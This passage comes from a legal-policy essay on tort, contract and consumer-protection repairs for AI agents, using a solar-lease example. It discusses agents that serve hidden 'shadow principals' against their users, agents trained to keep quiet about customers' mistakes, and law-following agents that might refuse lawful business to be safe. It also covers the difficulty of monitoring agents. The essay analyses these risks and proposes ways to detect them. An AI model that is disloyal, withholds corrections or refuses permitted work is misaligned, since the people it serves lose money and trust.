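Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that tort law needs refinement but no fundamental overhaul. He thinks AI mostly resembles traditional products, and that the law has handled complexity and uncertain causes before. As Abungu describes his position, developers or users can be liable in negligence if a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen the general kind of harm, even if the AI's exact mistake was a surprise.

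The boiler case mostly supports him. Hand's formula, the rule on superior ability and *The T.J. Hooper* are all at least 60 years old, and together they lead to sensible answers about when the landlord should have used an agent. A court only has to take the agent's abilities into account when it decides what care was reasonable.

His comparison with medical malpractice is less reassuring, because an agent may manage a building in ways that no engineer can follow. Experts could still re-run a decision with other agents and compare the results, but a difference would show only that the agent's decision was unusual, and it might have been better than the others.

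Herbosch also limits his article to "weak" AI, which does specific tasks and lacks general intelligence. That limit was more natural in 2025 than it is today, when agents carry out long projects in many fields. Courts can more easily foresee what might go wrong with a system that only reads boiler records than with one that also hires contractors, negotiates with tenants and writes its own software.

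Even when negligence law works as intended, it can leave victims uncompensated. Suppose the landlord takes every worthwhile precaution, but each year there is still a 1 in 10,000 chance that his agent causes an accident costing a tenant $1 million. If that happens, the tenant bears the loss because nobody was careless. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate such risks. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, thinks current law is inadequate and proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Herbosch can fairly reply that people also bear the losses from faultless accidents that don't involve AI. Whether victims should bear such losses when an AI agent causes the accident is a question about strict liability, which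 means liability without carelessness.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which consulted Abbott and other experts for its final statement, largely sides with Herbosch. It finds no conceptual reason why negligence law cannot apply to AI failures. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce considers careless users and developers of narrow applications more likely to be liable than companies that make general-purpose models, at least where someone uses the model in an unforeseeable or insufficiently tested way. Mishcon de Reya report an important addition to the earlier draft, concerning some duties that hospitals and employers cannot pass on to anyone else. They would probably be liable if an AI caused the harm they had to prevent, even if they used it carefully. The statement does not bind courts, though judges are likely to consider it.

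The American Law Institute has not finished its own project. It announced the work in 2024 and chose to write principles instead of a Restatement because there were too few decided cases to restate. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so it would apply to the tenant but not to the homeowner. Ballard Spahr's *Today's Podcast Episode* (2026) reported in May that the project was still in development and that preliminary drafts were already influencing legal debate. According to its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute scheduled a meeting on 26 June for advisers and members to discuss a draft.

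### The average consumer in EU law

EU consumer law has its own version of the reasonable person, the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Courts usually consider a commercial practice's effect on this consumer when deciding whether the practice is unfair. Such a consumer would presumably read all 41 pages of a solar lease and work out the present value of the payments.

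The EU's Court of Justice made this imagined person more human in *Compass Banca* (2024). An Italian bank had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The Italian competition authority thought this could make customers believe they had to buy the insurance to get the loan, a kind of influence psychologists call framing. The authority wanted the bank to leave seven days between signing the two contracts.

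The court kept the usual definition of the average consumer but accepted that cognitive biases can impair that consumer's decisions. It did not treat every practice that might trigger a bias as unfair. For example, offering a loan and insurance together is not always aggressive, and an authority has to show that it would materially distort a reasonably careful consumer's behaviour in the circumstances. If the practice is unfair, the authority may require a pause between signing the two contracts, unless a less intrusive measure would work.

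This reasoning could help an EU homeowner more than a rule for unusually vulnerable people. She could accept that she is an ordinary, sensible adult and argue that the agent exploited a bias such adults have, for example by repeatedly bringing up this month's electricity bill. Her expert could re-run the negotiation with ordinary consumers to test whether this tactic changed their decisions. But the Italian authority's remedy would probably not have helped her, because she already had nine days to think and the agent was there to answer every doubt.

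## Choosing a repair for a rule that fails

The Italian authority's seven-day pause was meant for customers who decide in a hurry, which was not the homeowner's problem. A repair has to match the way the rule failed:

- If a rule protects too little, legislators can help the weaker side, put duties on the stronger side or regulate the terms of the deal.
- If it voids too much, courts can use a narrower remedy, such as striking out one clause and enforcing the rest.
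- If it demands the impossible, the law can move the duty to someone who can meet it, usually the deployer.
- If it loses the evidence it needs, the law can make the deployer keep records, or stop requiring proof that nobody can get.

Each repair can cause a new failure, so it helps to decide beforehand what would show that it isn't working.

### An agent for the weaker side

The homeowner could have used her own AI agent to read all 41 pages, work out that she would pay about $67,000, and recall on the ninth day what the supplier's agent had told her on the second. This would narrow the capability gap without a court having to measure it. Tech Policy Press adds that such agents could help people get past manipulative website designs, find the best deals and check facts at scale.

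Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026 to encourage agents that act for users. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would require large online platforms to give a user's agent access on the same terms as the user. The agent would have to follow the user's instructions, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, and keep records that an auditor could check. The user could not waive these duties. The Federal Trade Commission would register the companies that provide agents and could remove those that broke the rules from the register. The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee.

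The bill does not settle when an agent can bind its user, or who pays if the agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a good hotel in New York and gets a much more expensive one than she expected. The bill also might not help the homeowner if the supplier leases its panels through its own website rather than a large platform.

People may also fail to notice that their agent is worse than the other side's, as in Project Deal. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn of an arms race that favours whoever has more computing power, data and skill. If the homeowner and the supplier each spend another $500 on a better agent and end up with the same lease they would have signed anyway, they have wasted $1,000 between them. If only the supplier can afford the better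 agent, the capability gap returns between their agents.

Worse, her agent may serve someone else. Stocker and Lehr use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms, advertisers and others whose interests an agent may quietly put ahead of its user's. They suggest that companies may move advertising money from websites to AI development as agents do more of the browsing. People with little technical skill are the most exposed, because they use agents as sold and can adjust little except the wording of their requests. Users also come to trust an agent that has served them well, which makes them more vulnerable if it later puts other interests first.

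If the company behind the homeowner's agent earned a commission from the supplier, she might be worse off than with no agent, because she would rely on its advice instead of reading the lease. Telling her about the commission might not help much, since labels did little for the book shoppers. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), which explains the bill's June draft, suggests that providers could earn money from affiliate links as long as the agent did not put its own interests above the consumer's.

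A single purchase isn't enough to check that condition, but a regulator could test the agent on several hundred invented customers, each choosing between the same two leases, and change only which supplier pays the commission. If the recommendations shift toward whichever supplier pays, the agent has a shadow principal.

American states also generally forbid anyone without a law licence to advise people about their particular legal situation. Software can usually explain what "severability" means, because that is general information. An agent would come much closer to practising law if it told the homeowner to refuse page 33 because a court in her state would probably not enforce it. The ban exists partly because clients can't judge whether an adviser is competent, and that reason applies to AI agents too. But under the ban, the supplier can generally use software to write its own lease,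 while the homeowner may be unable to get software's advice about it.

A better rule would let companies offer agents that advise on consumer contracts, provided the agents pass regular tests and the companies compensate people for bad advice. If people with approved agents still agreed to as many harmful clauses as people without approved agents, the tests would be too easy.

### Loyalty and candour

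The law has long imposed a duty of loyalty on people who act for others. A human agent may not profit personally from the client's deals, help the other side, compete with the client or use the client's confidential information for other purposes. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* explains that a general duty also spares the client from writing instructions for every situation in which the agent might act against her. The paper discusses several ways to adapt the duty to AI. The law could require AI agents to disclose conflicts of interest and keep their users' information confidential. It could also presume that an AI agent was disloyal until the agent justified its actions as being in the user's interests.

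Kolt doubts that the usual methods of control will be enough. Incentives such as profit-sharing work on people because people want money. An AI agent may have no such motive, and a developer who made it seek money would create the conflict of interest that the duty is meant to prevent. Many failures also come from incompetence, which incentives don't fix. Monitoring is expensive when agents work at superhuman speed, and it requires people to check systems that developers built to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they may have the same faults. Fines and prison do not deter software, and shutting down an agent can be costly for a business that depends on it.

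Part of this argument matters less if the law punishes the company behind the agent, because the company does want money. Monitoring remains a problem, since a fine gives a company little reason to prevent disloyalty that nobody can detect.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would rely more on software design. They treat agency law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for ways to build software that satisfies it. Their approach relies largely on APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to one another. For example, a bank's API could refuse any payment an AI agent attempts above the account holder's limit. This would stop the agent before it exceeds its authority, whereas a human agent may face a penalty afterwards.

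An interface is much less useful against disloyal advice, because an agent can recommend a bad lease through the same channel as a good one. Desai and Riedl find that computer scientists have left loyalty and conflicts of interest out of their theory of agents. They want developers to include both when training models to follow human values. That seems worth doing, but loyalty is harder to check than a payment limit. The test with two leases and a changing commission would be one way to check whether the training worked.

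All this concerns an agent's loyalty to its own user. The supplier's agent works for the supplier, and it cannot also be loyal to the homeowner, because every dollar it saves her costs the supplier a dollar. Stanford HAI, a research institute, proposes requiring the companies that develop and deploy agents to act in their users' best interests within the tasks those users delegate. The homeowner delegated nothing to the supplier's agent, so she was its counterparty unless it presented itself as her adviser.

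A duty of loyalty fits informed consent much better. A hospital can reasonably tell its agent to put the patient first, because the doctors it works with already owe her that duty. The duty would be failing if patients' choices shifted towards whichever treatment earned the hospital more.

For sellers' agents, a duty of candour is more realistic. The supplier's agent could go on promoting the lease, but it would have to:

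1. say whom it works for, and not call itself the customer's adviser;
2. answer direct questions about the contract completely;
3. correct any mistake about the written terms that it detects.

The third requirement resembles the Restatement's rule on silence, but it applies to what the agent detects, so the homeowner does not have to prove that any employee knew. Complying takes the supplier very little effort, since the agent can write a correction in a second. The supplier keeps whatever it has learned about roofs and sunlight and loses only the profit from misunderstandings.

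A supplier might respond by training its agent not to notice mistakes, or by having it give customers too many warnings. Testers could pose as customers who wrongly believe the payment is fixed and count how often the agent corrects them. They could then show the same messages to an unmodified copy of the underlying model and ask it whether the customer has misunderstood anything. If the copy spots the mistake 95 times in 100 and the supplier's agent corrects it only 20 times, somebody has probably trained or instructed the agent to keep quiet.

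### Agents that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers build agents to refuse to act illegally even when their users order them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents loyal to their users and willing to break the law for them. They would let the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them any rights.

The proposal restores a safeguard that companies lose when they replace their staff with AI agents. A manager who wants to defraud customers needs salesmen to go along, and some will refuse or report him. The proposal also addresses Kolt's worry that an agent devoted to one person may harm everyone else. The homeowner's own agent should not lie to the supplier about her income, however much she would gain.

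Building an agent to obey the law helps when a rule is sound but hard to enforce, and much less when the rule protects too little. The supplier's agent told the truth, let the homeowner take her time and may have broken no clear rule, so building it to obey the law might have changed nothing. Vague rules are also hard for an agent to follow, because it has to predict what a judge would call unconscionable. It might refuse lawful business to be safe, or look for the harshest clause that a court would still tolerate. Lawyers could test for both by giving it a mixture of legal and illegal instructions and counting how many legal ones it refuses and how many illegal ones it follows.

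The European Union may soon add to the laws such agents must obey. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains the main changes. Article 10 would forbid traders to design or run online interfaces in ways likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. An existing ban with similar wording covers only online platforms, but this one would cover every trader with an online interface. The Commission could add to a blacklist of forbidden designs without a new act of Parliament, and in the most widespread cases it could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

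The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only if someone suffers significant harm or probably will. Article 10, as the blog quotes it, has no such condition, so it could apply to a bank whose AI adviser costs each of a million customers a little. The homeowner would still have to show that the agent distorted her decision rather than informed it.

The proposed limit on personalised prices would not help her, because it applies only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. This benefits a supplier whose agent has detected a weakness that no employee knows about, unless the law treats the agent's knowledge as the supplier's.

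*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal gives consumers strong protection on AI agents and personalised prices. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at a digital rights group, welcomes much of the proposal but thinks it still leaves too much responsibility with users. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after they entered into force.

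### Regulating the deal itself

Legislators can also regulate the resulting contract rather than the conversation that led to it. A mandatory term protects the homeowner no matter how persuasive the agent was and whether or not she read the lease.

Page 33 is a good candidate for a statute that limits a supplier to its actual loss when a customer sells her house. After five years, the remaining payments are worth about $31,400 to the supplier. If the supplier gets back panels worth $10,000 and saves $2,000 in maintenance, its loss is about $19,400, and the homeowner would owe that instead of $53,700.

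A supplier that loses money on one term will try to recover it through another, and an AI agent can search far more terms than a legislature can ban. A standard lease that allows only changes in the customer's favour would be safer than a ban on individual terms. A homeowner who expects to move could still negotiate an easier exit. If suppliers' income from charges outside the standard terms rose after the law took effect, the agents would have found a way round it.

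Price limits are a cruder repair. Suppose the present value of lease payments, discounted at 7 per cent, could be no more than 25 per cent above the cash price. That would cut the present value of the homeowner's payments from $33,300 to $30,000. But suppliers might stop leasing to people with poor credit, who cost more to serve, and sellers who used to charge less might raise their prices to the limit. If so, regulators would see fewer leases in poorer districts and prices bunching just below the limit.

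Neither repair helps someone who pays a fair price for something she doesn't need. A cooling-off period might, because it lets people cancel once the persuasion has worn off. American federal rules allow three business days for many sales at the buyer's home, and EU law allows 14 days for most online purchases. Even 14 days may be too short, because Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in their 2025 political experiments that roughly 36 to 42 per cent of the AI's effect on opinions remained after about a month.

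A quiet period would suit the homeowner better, since she spent her nine days of thinking time talking to the agent. After she signed, the supplier's agent would have to stop contacting her for, say, two weeks. She would then receive one page stating the total cost and the cost of leaving early, and the lease would take effect only if she confirmed it. This would delay installation, and the supplier would lose some customers who forgot to reply.

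A regulator could test a two-week quiet period by randomly assigning some customers to it and letting the agent keep talking to the others before they confirm. If far fewer people confirm after the quiet period, some customers were probably going ahead only because the agent kept talking to them, though the regulator would have to allow for people who forgot to confirm. If both groups confirm equally often, either persuasion mattered little or two weeks is too short. Testing several lengths would help show which.

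### Records and the burden of proof

*Governing AI Agents* points out that AI agents can automatically keep detailed records of what they do, which few human agents could manage. It describes proposals to give agents identifiers, watch them in real time and log their activity. It also warns that an agent's written reasoning is unreliable and can be too long for a user to follow.

The most useful record would therefore let an expert rerun the negotiation. The supplier should have to keep the messages, the instructions it gave the agent, whatever the agent had stored about the homeowner, and access to the version of the model it used. If the supplier couldn't produce them, the court would presume that they supported the homeowner's case.

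A legislature could go further and shift the burden of proof. Once a customer showed a large capability gap and a harsh term, the deployer would have to prove that its agent had not exploited the gap. This is fair as far as evidence goes, because the deployer can re-run its own agent much more cheaply than she can. The AI AGENT Act, by contrast, would presume that an agent certified by a recognised body complies until somebody proves otherwise. A certificate is reasonable evidence of how an agent behaves in general but poor evidence of how it treated one customer over nine days, so a careful re-run should outweigh it.

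Both sides could misuse these rules. A log of the homeowner's messages contains private facts about her family, and the supplier might use it to train a more persuasive agent. Small firms may struggle to store all the required records. The burden on suppliers is too heavy if they lose even when re-runs find no advantage, and too light if a certificate nearly always ends the case.

Few people will sue over a small loss, even with good records. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no hearing. A human arbitrator reviews each decision. A similar service might make small claims about AI agents affordable. Human review would matter more there than it does for builders, because a customer would have to trust a second AI system that she cannot check.

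### Making the deployer pay without proof of fault

Strict liability suits cases where the evidence of knowledge or carelessness has disappeared.

It also removes a bad incentive. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who notes that the more autonomous an agent is, the less likely people are to be liable for it. A company could then reduce its liability by controlling its AI agent less. Kolt would instead consider who was best able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to put it right. That may be the developer if the fault lies deep in the model, but it is usually the deployer if the harm comes from a sales campaign.

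Strict liability works well for injuries. If a landlord's AI agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 million accident, however careful he is, the expected cost is $100 a year. He can insure against the accident and add the premium to the rents, and an injured tenant gets compensated. He also has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought of.

False statements are another suitable case, because a court can usually tell whether a statement was false without asking who knew it was. The danger is that agents will avoid answering questions, as the seller in *Snyder v. Lovercheck* might have done if liable for honest mistakes. Regulators could check for this by asking agents the same factual questions before and after the change. If the agents began to avoid answering, the duty to answer direct questions would have to make up for it.

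Strict liability for persuasion would be a mistake. A buyer who regrets a fair deal has not clearly been harmed, so courts would have to decide which regrets count. Almost every sale by an agent could lead to a claim.

American politicians have mostly focused on more dramatic harms. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley used a hearing on 30 September to promote a planned bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers.

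### Which repair suits which doctrine

| Doctrine | Main failure | Most promising repair | Sign that it isn't working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of knowledge | Loses evidence | Count what the agent received and used in dealing with that customer, and require records | Deployers keep less and less |
| Assent and the duty to read | Protects too little | An agent for the customer, and standard terms for what she can't negotiate | Her agent favours suppliers that pay its provider |
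| Fraud | Loses evidence | Strict liability for false statements, and a duty to correct mistakes | Agents avoid direct questions |
| Unconscionability | Protects too little, or voids too much if the gap alone is enough | Mandatory terms, and moving the burden of proof once a harsh term appears | New charges appear outside the mandatory terms |
| Undue influence | Protects too little | A quiet period followed by confirmation | As many people confirm as without it, whatever its length |
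| Mental capacity | Protects too little against agents | Leave the threshold alone and use the other repairs | Ordinary adults still make clearly harmful deals |
| Informed consent | Protects too little against steering | A duty of loyalty to the patient | Choices follow the hospital's income |
| Negligence | Demands the impossible, or leaves victims unpaid | Count the human work in the cost of care, with strict liability for injuries | Small firms give up agents that made them safer |

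### Repairing the solar lease

A court could make some of these repairs without waiting for a legislature. It could treat the supplier as having known about the homeowner's message on the sixth day, strike out page 33 as unconscionable, and, if the supplier had deleted the agent's records, hold that against it.

If the court found that the supplier had taken advantage of her mistake, it would have to choose a remedy. Cancelling the lease would mean removing the panels from her roof. Holding the supplier to the fixed $210 payment she thought she had agreed to would be less disruptive. It would save her about $16,600 over 20 years, or about $6,600 in present value at a 7 per cent discount rate. The supplier would still receive about 11 per cent more than the cash price.

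The duty of candour would have been less burdensome for everyone. On the sixth day the agent would have had to reply that the payment rises every year and reaches about $360 a month, and she could have made her decision knowing the right figure.

A homeowner who understood everything but signed because the supplier's agent was so persuasive needs legislation, most usefully the limit on what she owes if she moves and the quiet period. An agent of her own would also help, if she could find one that no supplier pays. If she confirmed the lease after two weeks without hearing from the supplier's agent, a court should normally enforce it, even if she later wished she had bought the panels outright.
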